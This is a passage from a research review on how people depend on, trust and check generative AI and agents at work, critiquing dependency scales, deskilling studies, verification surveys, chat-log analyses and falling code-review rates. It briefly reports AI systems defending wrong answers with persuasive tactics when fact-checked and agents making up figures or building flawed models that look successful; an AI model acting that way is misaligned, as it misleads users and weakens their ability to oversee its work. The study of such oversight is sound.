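Two scales have other origins. *Effect of GenAI Dependency on University Students' Academic Achievement* (Jia, Pan and Neary, 2025) uses media system dependency theory, which holds that people come to depend on a medium because it controls information they need to reach their goals. This is close to Emerson's view. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) draws on theories of motivation and of one-sided emotional bonds. It separates instrumental dependency, which is relying on a language model for decisions and tasks, from relationship dependency, which is treating it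 as a companion.

| Scale | Participants | Items | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 1,333 people in the US and Singapore | 11 | Preoccupation, negative consequences, withdrawal |
| AIDep-22 | 800 students at one Chinese university | 22 | Emotional, functional, cognitive, loss of control |
| GAI Dependence Scale | 597 people recruited online, average age about 30 | 19 | Intensity of use, content dependency, withdrawal, negative consequences |
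| Adapted Internet Addiction Test | 576 students | 15 | Cognitive integration and habit, loss of autonomy |
| Media dependency scale | 418 students in one Chinese province | 12 | Affective, behavioural, cognitive |
| LLM-D12 | 526 frequent or dependent users in the UK, aged 18 to 45 | 12 | Instrumental, relationship |

Three of the six scales come from studies of students alone, and students and employees have different reasons for doing a task. Students write essays mainly to learn from writing them, so having an agent write one defeats the purpose, whereas employees write claims reports for other people to read. Wu and colleagues note that efficiency is the main measure of a tool at work, whereas learning requires some difficulty. An answer that signals a problem in a student, such as a preference for letting AI gather information, may therefore be unremarkable in an employee.

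### Trust and reliance in the dependency scales

Many of the items concern trust or reliance rather than dependency. The content dependency factor of the GAI Dependence Scale includes an item about trust, "I completely trust the information provided by GAI", and one about reliance without editing, "I often copy the content generated by GAI without any changes". *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* says that this factor "directly captures excessive trust in GAI outputs". Similarly, Jia and colleagues count trust in AI, satisfaction and a sense of security as part of "affective dependency", along with anxiety when AI is unavailable.

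This can rank people in the wrong order. Suppose Chen completes the GAI Dependence Scale, which has seven response options. He gives a 7, for strong agreement, to the three items saying that he uses AI frequently, couldn't complete tasks perfectly without it and lacks confidence working alone. He gives the other 16 items a 2, since he never copies anything unchecked and feels no craving. His average is 53/19, or 2.8.

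A careless colleague gives a 7 to all eight items on intensity of use and content dependency. He could easily write the reports himself, so he gives the other 11 items a 2. His average is 78/19, or 4.1, which makes him look much more dependent than Chen, even though he would keep working during an outage and Chen would not.

Ana would cause the opposite problem. Her deadlines leave her no alternative to the agent, but she distrusts it, so every trust item lowers her dependency score. A poor opinion of AI is not unusual among dependent people. Wu, Ni and colleagues (*AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, 2026) surveyed 400 students and found that students who were more anxious about AI also tended to be more dependent on it.

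One item in AIDep-22 combines the statement "I delegate almost all my academic tasks to AI" with the reason that AI does them "faster and better than I do". Ana could agree with only the first part, and Ben, who admires his agent but seldom opens it, with only the second. Somebody who agrees with both has reported a behaviour and a belief about the AI's ability, but not whether she could manage without the AI. Factor analysis doesn't reveal this problem, because the item's strong loading of 0.78 on functional dependence means only that students answered it much as they answered the other items in that group.

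Two other AIDep-22 items contradict each other. One is "I can no longer manage complex academic tasks without the assistance of AI", and the other describes people who are "capable of completing tasks without AI" but "cannot resist using it". Agreeing with either raises the total score by the same amount, even though the first is about lost ability or a lack of alternatives and the second is about something like addiction in a person who still has the ability.

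The AIDep-22 results suggest that a total score is a poor summary. The four factors correlate with one another at only 0.21 to 0.26, so a student who has trouble controlling her use of AI is only slightly more likely than others to feel unable to work without it. The whole scale still has an alpha of 0.87, but mostly because it is long. By the formula for alpha, 22 items need an average correlation of only about 0.23 to reach that figure.

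On the GAI Dependence Scale, too, content dependency has a correlation of only 0.25 with negative consequences, such as feeling lazier or less creative. People who copy AI output often don't think it has harmed them, though some may have been harmed without noticing.

The total score on that scale also correlated at 0.87 with a six-item scale that other researchers had adapted from a Facebook addiction questionnaire. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* treats this as evidence of validity but also argues that the six items may miss what is distinctive about dependence on AI. These claims are hard to reconcile because the correlation is above 0.8, the conventional limit for distinct constructs. The 13 extra items therefore seem to add little to the total score, even if the separate factors are informative.

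The scales also give conflicting results about confidence. Students with higher AIDep-22 scores had less confidence in their academic abilities (a correlation of −0.46). Jia and colleagues found that more dependent students had more confidence, but called this confidence "false" because the same students reported lower achievement. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, students who were more confident in the field where they mostly used AI were slightly more dependent on it (0.235).

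The three studies may conflict partly because they measured confidence in different ways. The content of the dependency items probably matters too. AIDep-22 includes "I feel inadequate in my studies without the support of AI", which is nearly a question about low confidence, whereas confident people could agree with Jia and colleagues' items on security and satisfaction. All three abstracts use the word "dependency", so readers can't tell from that word alone that the items differ.

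LLM-D12 avoids much of the overlap with trust because its researchers measured trust separately. After they controlled for general attitudes to AI, internet addiction and enjoyment of thinking, trust only modestly predicted instrumental dependency (standardised coefficient of 0.18). This suggests that people can depend on a language model for decisions without trusting it especially highly.

But LLM-D12 barely covers what people can do without AI. Yankouskaya and colleagues began with 26 items and dropped seven because people with higher overall scores didn't consistently give higher answers to them. All seven were reverse-worded, so that agreement indicated less dependency, and one was labelled "same performance without". They later dropped another item, labelled "more work without", because it overlapped statistically with other items. The remaining items about working without a language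 model concern feeling "less confident" and "somewhat uneasy", and the resulting scale is mostly about preferences and feelings. Reverse-worded items often confuse people, so rewording them might have worked better than removing them.

### Is it an illness to need a useful tool?

Some psychologists doubt that addiction is the right model. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", mainly because they see too little evidence that chatbot use causes people serious harm or stops them from functioning. Without such evidence, a questionnaire adapted from addiction research may count ordinary enthusiasm as a symptom.

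The objection is strongest for tools that people use at work. An analyst who loses her agent the afternoon before a deadline has good reason to be irritable, so she may agree with an item such as "I feel frustrated, irritable, or anxious if I am not allowed to use GAI". She might feel the same about losing her spreadsheet or the office's electricity. Her distress comes from structural dependency, and craving is an unlikely explanation if she doesn't think about the agent during a two-week holiday.

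Scale developers have responded to this objection in different ways. Alkan and colleagues report that Goh and colleagues left out *tolerance*, which in addiction research means needing increasing amounts of something to get the same effect. A person's growing use of AI may just show that she has become more efficient with it. For example, an analyst who used an agent for charts last year and now uses it for whole reports doesn't need more AI to produce the same chart. Goh and colleagues also dropped mood regulation because it overlapped with negative consequences. They kept preoccupation and withdrawal, however, so the objection still applies to part of their scale.

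Yankouskaya and colleagues agree with much of the objection. They warn that clinical criteria could label adaptive behaviour as an illness, and say that dependency on a language model doesn't necessarily indicate dysfunction. Zhu and colleagues likewise define AI dependency as functional rather than pathological, but the items in their scale come from a test of compulsive internet use. They call this an important limitation and describe the scale as an adapted indicator rather than an established measure.

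Wu and colleagues separate heavy use from loss of control. In their view, a student who uses AI intensively for one project isn't dependent, but one who keeps refining an answer long after it has stopped improving may be. The distinction is reasonable, and the weak correlations between their scale's factors support it. They also call the scale "diagnostic" and count an average of 3.5 out of 5 or more as high dependence. To justify that threshold, they would have to show that people above it fare noticeably worse than people below it on some measure other than a questionnaire.

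Some people may still have an addiction-like relationship with AI. In Goh and colleagues' studies, people with higher scores also had more procrastination, more loneliness and lower task performance. These associations justify further research, although lonely people or procrastinators may turn to AI more.

### Dependence and engagement at work

Researchers have studied employees much less than students. One exception is *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* (Wen, Lei and Liu, 2025), which examined whether dependence on AI predicts later work engagement, meaning the energy, dedication and concentration people bring to their jobs. Employees recruited through six Chinese companies were surveyed in June 2024, December 2024 and June 2025. Of the 1,212 who started, 1,108 completed all three surveys.

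Wen and colleagues measured dependence in the first survey with eight items adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, such as "I rely too much on AI" and "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". Employees who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale were 0.36 standard deviations less engaged a year later. That is a considerable difference, especially after adjusting for their initial engagement, age, gender, industry, position and amount of AI use.

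Confidence at work, which the researchers measured in the second survey, accounted for about 40% of the association. More dependent employees were less confident after six months, and less confident employees were less engaged six months after that. The remaining association was about twice as strong for men (−0.27) as for women (−0.14).

The order of the surveys makes it less likely that low engagement caused the dependence. But Wen and colleagues didn't measure confidence in the first survey, so they can't show that it fell. Some employees may have lacked confidence from the start, and this may have led them both to depend on AI and to lose interest in their work later. The study also didn't measure skill, and an employee can lose confidence without becoming less capable, particularly if she compares herself with a fast machine.

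It is also unclear which kind of dependency the eight items measure. About 62% of the employees used AI for less than half an hour a day, and a quarter for less than ten minutes. Ten minutes a day may be enough to make someone structurally dependent if an agent can produce a week's work in that time, but such brief use doesn't suggest a compulsion. The item "I rely too much on AI" also requires people to judge themselves. Dee may never have wondered whether she relies too much, while a conscientious colleague who checks everything could worry about it constantly. The study may therefore show that employees who are uneasy about their use of AI become less engaged.

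### Taking the AI away

Questionnaires ask people to imagine working without AI. In a removal test, they do it. Two quantities are useful here:

- *removal gap* = performance with AI now − performance without AI now
- *skill loss* = performance without AI before − performance without AI now

Suppose the analyst got 80% of her forecasts right before she had an agent. She now gets 95% right with it and 70% without it. Her removal gap is 25 points, but only 10 of those are skill she has lost. The other 15 are the agent's improvement on her original accuracy. A colleague who also started at 80%, and now gets 95% with the agent and 80% without it, has a gap of 15 points but has lost no skill. Both would truthfully agree that they do worse without AI, so their agreement doesn't show whether either has lost skill.

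The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI that points out possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

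In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without the AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have become worse at searching once they were used to a machine that searched with them. However, the study was observational, and other things also changed. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors could have been more tired or rushed. They also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, lower than their earlier rate without it. In the terms above, the removal gap was 2.9 percentage points and the apparent skill loss was 6.0. If the AI helped at all, something else must have lowered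 detection both with and without it. That could be the loss of skill, since a doctor still has to guide the camera when the AI is on, but it could equally be the workload or a different mix of patients.

An experiment can deal with this problem by randomly choosing who gets AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, did this with 52 mostly junior software developers. They completed coding tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The AI group also finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

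These developers had failed to gain a skill, rather than losing one they already had. An employer might not notice the difference in a new recruit who learned the job with an agent from the first day, but the two problems need different remedies. An experienced analyst who has lost a skill may only need to practise it, whereas a recruit who never learned it has to be taught.

The groups differed most on questions about debugging, which is finding and fixing errors in code. Weaker debugging skills could also make it harder for the developers to check an AI's work later. But scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who left most of the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions averaged 65% or more. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may reflect how keen they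 were to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would grow or shrink over months of work.

### What a removal test can measure

A questionnaire can measure dependency only if people know how they would manage without AI, and dependency can make this harder to know. Wu and colleagues note that students who do good work with AI may credit themselves with the result, which hides a decline in their skills. Yet they ask students whether they agree that their "ability to independently analyze and solve problems has declined". To answer, students have to compare their current ability with a past ability they may not remember well. A student who still works alone now and then, and finds it harder than before, will probably agree, while one who hasn't worked alone for two years may disagree because they haven't noticed a decline, even if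 theirs is larger.

Jia and colleagues' finding of "false" confidence has the same limitation. Their students reported their own confidence and achievement. To establish that the confidence was false, the researchers would have needed to see what the students could do without AI.

A removal test doesn't rely on anyone's self-knowledge, but a simple one won't show which kind of dependency is present. If Chen produces a poor report in a day without his agent, he may lack the skill or the time, or he may be too anxious about losing the tool to concentrate. His manager could learn more by giving him three weeks. If the report is then good, he still has the skill and his dependency is structural, but if it is still poor, he needs training.

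The result also depends on how long the test lasts and whether staff know the date in advance. People may do badly on the first day because they are out of practice and recover within a week, in which case the loss of skill is real but easy to reverse. A short outage may also hide a problem, since Chen could spend two days on his email and catch up afterwards. If staff know the date, they can finish the difficult work before it and make the office look more resilient than it is.

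Who loses the agent matters most for structural dependency. If only Chen loses his, he can ask a colleague to run the figures on hers, and the reports will go out on time. That colleague is one of his alternatives in Emerson's sense. When the supplier has an outage, everyone loses the agent at once and the alternative disappears. A firm could therefore take the agent away from one employee at a time, find that the work always gets done, and still be unable to produce any reports during an outage.

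## Verification as an activity, and why it is not the opposite of trust

Chen can't do his job without his AI agent, but he still catches its 12 wrong figures a month because he compares every figure with its source. This activity is verification, and people often treat it as the opposite of trust. If the insurance analyst doesn't check a report, her manager may conclude that she trusts the agent too much, when she may only have been short of time.

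### What counts as a check

Verification requires evidence, and an act gives evidence about an output only if its result would probably have been different had the output been wrong. If the analyst reads her twelve pages for typos, she hasn't checked the claims total, because the sentence would read just as well with the wrong number in it. If she remembers last quarter's total and notices that this one is ten times as large, she has checked it, though only for very large errors.

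For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week how they thought critically about its output. In their written answers, 125 described checking the output against objective criteria, such as whether a program ran without errors, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. Only 23 described checking the sources that the AI itself had cited.

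The finished document doesn't reliably show whether someone checked the AI's work. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who reuses an output without editing it may have thought carefully before leaving it alone. The analyst could also rewrite every heading in a report without opening the ledger.

When an AI is asked to check its own work, its reply is usually weak evidence that the work is right. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 figures right, and when the analyst asks "Are you sure?" it withdraws four of the ten wrong ones and stands by the other 96. A figure it stands by is then right 94% of the time, up from 90%. If it had stood by all 100, she would have learned nothing. The reply may also be more convincing than it should be. The consultancy Deloitte cites a study in which AI responded to workers' fact-checks by using many persuasive tactics to defend its first answer. The analyst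 would do better to ask which row of the ledger a figure came from and then look at that row.

Rejecting an output isn't verification either. If Ana deleted every third report unread, she would let fewer errors through, but she wouldn't know which reports contained them. Verification also often ends in acceptance. Chen, for example, accepts 188 of the 200 figures he checks.

### Willingness, ability, opportunity and cost

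An employee may fail to check because she doesn't want to, doesn't know how, has nothing to check against, or doesn't have time. Ana is willing, since she has seen her agent make up a figure, but her deadlines leave her too little time to check. A new recruit might open the ledger every time and still miss errors because he doesn't know that the firm books late claims separately. A warning about AI mistakes would help neither of them, although it might help a colleague who had never thought of checking.

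Lee and colleagues found similar barriers in their participants' accounts, and grouped them under awareness, motivation and ability. They put time pressure under motivation, though people under time pressure arguably lack time rather than motivation. The difference matters to employers because people who are too busy to check need more time, and telling them to be more diligent won't provide it.

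Users may have less opportunity to verify AI answers than the wording of those answers suggests. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined recorded chatbot conversations, including 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a reply from the user. About 31.9% of these answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The software used to find the appeals was often wrong, and a small audit suggests that it correctly identified them in only about 21% of the answers. Even at that rate, about 16 answers appealed to authority for every one that contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were exported, so users may have had somewhat more to check than the records show.

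Dee's choice was between checking her agent's output and accepting it, but an employee can also ignore the agent and do the task by hand. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *c* the cost of a check, *h* the cost of doing the task by hand and *L* the cost of an error that gets through. If a check catches every error, and the person then redoes the task by hand, the expected costs are:

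- accept without checking: *pL*
- check, and redo if wrong: *c* + *ph*
- ignore the agent and do it by hand: *h*

Suppose checking an agent's output takes 15 minutes, doing the task by hand takes an hour, and an undetected error wastes four hours. Accepting the output unchecked takes the least time on average if the probability of an error is below about 8% (15/180). Doing the task by hand takes the least time if the probability is above 75%, and checking does if it is in between.

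An employee who expects the agent to be wrong 5% of the time and one who expects it to be wrong 80% of the time both have good reason not to check its output. The first uses the output as it is, and the second doesn't use it at all. If the second employee trusted the agent a little more, she might start checking, and if she trusted it a great deal, she might stop again. Trust could therefore affect each of these decisions and still have almost no overall correlation with checking.

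### Does trust reduce checking?

According to Pyae (2026) in *Verification Without Distrust*, the dominant assumption, inherited from research on automation, is that more trust means less checking. Some findings support this. In *Show me the evidence*, for example, people who reported more trust made less use of the evidence behind the AI's verdicts.

Pyae tested the assumption that trust and verification are opposites in a survey of 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. About two thirds agreed that they double-check, and slightly over a third agreed that they trust the answers.

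This is less decisive than it looks. Each quality rests on a single item, so random error could be hiding a real relationship. If each item had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.30 would show up as

−0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −0.15,

which is at the very edge of the interval. Pyae acknowledges the problem and concludes only that a moderate or stronger inverse relationship is absent. Even that may be a little too strong.

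The estimate also depends heavily on a few participants. Five of the 153 gave the same answer to all ten items, and excluding them changed the correlation from 0.01 to −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04). People who answer 5 to every item report both high trust and a lot of checking, so a few of them can hide a negative relationship. The new estimate is still compatible with no relationship, but the size of the change makes the original estimate weak evidence.

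Pyae recruited participants from technology-oriented online communities, and about 70% were students, mostly in computing and engineering. The participants may have learned to double-check routinely. Nearly half chose the midpoint of the trust item, perhaps because their trust depends on the task.

Lee and colleagues got a different result. Their participants described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI for work, and reported thinking critically on 59% of them. They were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output.

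| | Pyae | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 chatbot users, mostly students | 319 people who used generative AI at work |
| Attitude | General trust in the chatbot's answers | Confidence in the AI for one particular task |
| Outcome | A habit of double-checking | Whether they thought critically on that occasion |
| Other factors taken into account | None in the main correlation | Self-confidence, type of task, tendency to reflect and others |
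| Result | No detectable relationship | More confidence in AI, less critical thinking |

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that one study measured general trust and the other measured confidence in a particular task. Chen might trust his agent moderately overall, but only glance at the totals, which it nearly always gets right, while checking its forecasts line by line. A question about his general trust wouldn't capture this difference. Lee and colleagues also measured general trust in generative AI, using a separate six-item questionnaire, but their summary of results doesn't list it among the correlates of critical thinking. The two surveys may therefore agree more than their main findings suggest.

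The studies also measure different outcomes. Lee and colleagues include setting a goal and rewording a prompt in critical thinking, and a person can do less of either without checking less. Combining such activities is risky because they can relate to trust differently. In Pyae's data, asking the chatbot to improve its answer, telling it that it is wrong and wanting to approve its actions all had small positive correlations with trust (0.19 to 0.23), but double-checking did not. These correlations were weaker and not statistically significant when Pyae used ranks instead of raw scores, but they don't suggest that people who trust a chatbot stop intervening.

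Cause and effect could run in either direction in both surveys. Someone who never looked for errors in a task will have found none and may remember the AI as very capable, which would make trust and checking look like opposites. Someone like Chen may trust his agent because he has checked thousands of its figures and knows how often it is right, in which case trust and checking would rise together.

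Less thinking doesn't always mean over-reliance, either. A worker who is confident that AI can put a list in alphabetical order, and doesn't reflect much on the result, is probably using her time well. To find out whether the participants' confidence was justified, Lee and colleagues would have needed to know how good the outputs were.

### Asking people whether they check

Survey estimates of how many workers fail to check AI output vary widely with the question asked. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of employees have used AI output in their work without evaluating it. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a survey of over 1,000 employed Americans, found that 35% rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. An employee who usually checks AI output but once failed to would count toward the 66% but not the 35%.

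Melbourne Business School also reports that 56% have made mistakes in their work because of AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% had both used unevaluated output and made a mistake. Those mistakes may have been in work they did evaluate, since people can evaluate an output and still miss its errors.

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed a 13-item questionnaire, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale. Its items form three factors: *verification* of the source and content of AI output, *motivation* to understand how models work and where they fail, and *reflection* on the wider implications of relying on them. They conducted six studies with 1,365 participants in total.

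In the sixth study, participants fact-checked claims in a task that used ChatGPT. People with higher scores on the scale checked more often and in more varied ways, and their judgements were more accurate. This is better evidence of criterion validity than most trust questionnaires have, because it links scores to both behaviour and accuracy.

Unlike a routine quarterly report, though, a fact-checking task makes it fairly obvious that something may need checking. The scale also covers willingness and a little of ability, but not opportunity or cost, so Ana could score high and still have no time to check anything. An employee could also raise her total by thinking hard about AI's effects on society, without verifying any figures, so an employer would learn more from the verification items alone.

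Lau and colleagues also found that people who used AI more often scored higher, which does not fit the assumption that heavy users are careless. Frequent users may have met more errors and learned to look for them, or they may just have had more occasions to think of themselves as careful.

A trust questionnaire has also produced something like a measure of checking. Alon and colleagues adapted an older questionnaire about automation to generative AI and gave it to 2,169 adults. The items didn't fall into their original groups and instead formed three new ones: competence and reliability, familiarity, and caution. The caution group came from the negatively worded items, which researchers usually reverse-score and count as a lack of trust. Alon and colleagues interpret it as an inclination to verify, and offer the resulting TiAI scale as a measure of calibrated reliance.

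One of their reasons is that reliability was higher when they did not reverse-score the negative items. This is weaker support than it seems. Reversing every item in a group doesn't change its alpha, because the correlations between the items stay the same. The improvement must therefore come from scoring negative and positive items together, so people who agreed with the favourable statements tended, on balance, to agree with the unfavourable ones too. Prudent users who know both the strengths and the limits of AI would answer that way, but so would people who agree with whatever they read. That tendency to agree also makes the two factors in Jian's scale hard to interpret.

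Their other, more persuasive reason is that people with more experience of generative AI rated its competence higher and felt more familiar with it, but experience was more weakly associated with caution. This suggests that confidence in an AI doesn't simply make people less cautious, as it would if confidence and caution were opposite ends of one attitude.

Even so, caution is different from reliance, and a TiAI score has the same limitation as a trust score. Two employees could get identical scores even if one uses an agent that is right 99.9% of the time and the other uses one that is right only 70% of the time. To estimate calibration, their employer would still need the agents' error rates and a log of what the employees do with the output. A questionnaire could get a little closer by asking staff how often they check each of two named agents whose error rates the employer knows.

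### What conversation logs record

Researchers can use chat logs to study verification without relying on self-reports. Biswas and Lin took 489,283 chatbot answers, and the user's next message after each, from two public collections of conversations and used a language model to label the users' messages. *Checking* meant asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, *challenging* meant disputing the answer or proposing a correction, and *accepting* meant continuing without doing either. When the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies were checks or challenges.

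People may have checked some of the other 71.3% in ways the logs don't record, such as clicking on sources or searching in another window. If the analyst opened the ledger, confirmed the total and then asked for a chart, her message would count as accepting, even though checking the source is one of the best ways to verify an answer. Asking "Are you sure?" and believing the reply is one of the worst ways, but it would count as checking.

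It also leaves out answers that got no reply, including the last answer in a conversation, which is often the one the user uses. If each of the 98,007 conversations in the data ended with an answer from the chatbot, the study left out about one answer in six.

The labels are reasonably good. A human reviewer looked at 200 messages that the model had labelled as checking and 200 that it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. But the reviewer didn't look for checks that the model had missed, so the true rate could be higher than 28.7%.

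Logs are more useful for showing where people question an AI. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, people checked or challenged the AI in over 70% of those exchanges. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in this group, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. Technical advice often fails visibly when someone tries it, unlike a dull paragraph. These differences fit the idea that people decide task by task whether to check, but the logs don't measure trust, so they can't show what part it plays.

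### When somebody else does the checking

At work, the person who uses an AI's output often isn't the one who checks it. An analyst might send an AI-generated report unchecked because the finance team reconciles every total before the board sees it. She would score low on the questionnaire item "I double-check it", even though the firm's verification could be excellent.

Adding a second checker can also let more errors through, even when nobody is especially careless. Suppose one careful person catches 80% of errors, so 20% get through. The firm then adds a second checker, and each catches only half of the errors because they count on the other. If they miss errors independently, 25% get through (0.5 × 0.5).

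Software companies have the most detailed records of such checks. Developers submit changes to a program as *pull requests*, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at one company. Its chief technology officer had announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the developers had roughly doubled their output, and the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

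The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Out of every 100 changes before, colleagues reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. Those 100 changes grew to 310, of which colleagues reviewed about 211 and left about 99 unreviewed. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes, but the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold.

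The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. A typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but came to approve about twice as many changes without comment. A reviewer who leaves no comment may have read every line and found nothing to say, but it is hard to believe that this became so much more common just as the workload doubled and the changes got longer.

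The doubled load is enough to explain why reviewers did less on each change, even if nobody trusted AI more. The developers' attitudes may have changed too, but the records cover only what they did. A trust questionnaire could have given the same result before and after the announcement while the company's checks were weakening.

Automated review filled much of the gap, with the share of pull requests reviewed by an AI rising from about 19% to 84%. These reviews can find real errors, and they are better evidence than asking the AI that wrote the code whether it is sure, at least if the two AIs don't tend to miss the same errors. But a developer who merges a change because the AI reviewer found nothing wrong is relying on that reviewer too.

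The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that the company didn't suffer a wave of obvious failures. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, and colleagues were looking at a smaller share of the changes. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and paid for tools without usage limits, so other companies may have seen smaller shifts.

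*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder pattern in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Colleagues were already reviewing only about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, which was a lower share than for other people.

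## Delegating to agents: what changes when the AI does the task

Experiments on AI advice usually record a person's answer before and after she sees the AI's. When the insurance analyst delegates her quarterly report to an agent, she writes a paragraph of instructions, gives the agent access to the claims database, perhaps approves a plan, and later receives twelve pages. This process doesn't produce the information that most measures of reliance require, such as a record of her own answer before she saw the agent's.

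### Why the advice formulas stop working

The analyst never works out her own claims total, so there are no first answers from which to calculate RAIR or RSR.

Weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate, is more misleading because it still seems to work. If the analyst sends the agent's total unchanged, her final estimate equals the advice, so the result is 1 for almost any first estimate she might have made. Chen, who checks everything, would score 1 for each correct figure he keeps, and so would a colleague who kept the same figures without opening the file.

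An employer could ask other analysts to do the same work by hand, but that would show only how often people are right without the agent. Suppose the analysts get 60 of 100 figures right and the agent gets 80. Both could be right on anywhere from 40 to 60 of the figures, so the analysts alone could be right on anywhere from 0 to 20. RSR has that last number as its denominator, so it can't be calculated from these totals. The employer could instead make the analyst write her own report first, but then there would be little point in delegating the report.

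It is also unclear what counts as accepting the agent's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions for each message from the user. An analyst who uses an agent this way to produce a report might reject one chart, ask for a new table and never look at the appendix. If she sends the report with four of its 200 figures wrong, she has accepted one wrong output or four, depending on whether the whole report or each figure counts as an output.

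Long texts and code often have no single correct answer either (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Even a calculation can lack one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people use a web agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The three participants who noticed that daily ticket prices varied disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price, so the same answer could be right for one of them and wrong for another.

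An agent also needs permissions, which an adviser doesn't. If the analyst lets it delete files in a shared folder and it deletes none, her report is unaffected and none of the formulas measures her decision to allow it. She has still relied on the agent, perhaps unwisely, because reliance includes letting a system act.

| Measure | What is missing when an agent does the task |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | A separate decision by the person to compare with the agent's |
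| Switch fraction | The person's first answer |
| Weight of advice | The person's first estimate |
| RAIR and RSR | The person's first answer, and often the correct one |
| Share of AI errors accepted | Often the correct answer, and a clear way to count acceptances |

### A hiring task with a hidden flaw

For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, researchers watched 20 professionals at one large technology company use the GitHub Copilot agent on the same task. Five were data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Candidates normally had several days to complete it without AI, but the participants had 30 minutes.

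Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. They were told that the data didn't record who had left, so they needed to invent a substitute. Without guidance, the agent did this badly. For example, it might label everyone who works late and attends few meetings as a leaver, then train a model to predict leavers from those same two measures. The model could be over 90% accurate, but only because it has learned the agent's own rule. This flaw, known as *label leakage*, is easy to miss because the finished notebook, a document combining code, results and text, looks like a success.

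Fifteen participants built a model in a notebook. Eleven of those notebooks contained the flaw, and none of the 11 people noticed it. The researchers classed participants as experts or novices by their self-reported experience and skill in data science. Four of the six experts who built a model missed the flaw, as did seven of the nine novices, so expertise gave little protection.

People who had reported more trust before the task were more confident afterwards that their output was good (rank correlation ρ = 0.68), but their notebooks weren't significantly more complete or valid. If an employer asks staff how confident they are in an agent's work, the answers might therefore reflect their trust more than the quality of the work.

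The trust score combines two items about trust with two about comfort with delegating, one of which concerns "high-stakes professional tasks". Comfort with delegating is closer to an intention than to trust as Lee and See define it, and either pair of items could account for the score's link with confidence. The lack of a link with quality is also uncertain, because only 17 notebooks contained enough to grade for validity. With so few, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant.

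The researchers also used a five-level scale to rate human involvement for each participant. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H2 it needs minimal input, at H3 person and agent are equal partners, at H4 the person leads, and at H5 the agent can't work without continuous human involvement. Participants chose their own level, and two researchers also assigned each participant a level after studying the recordings and logs.

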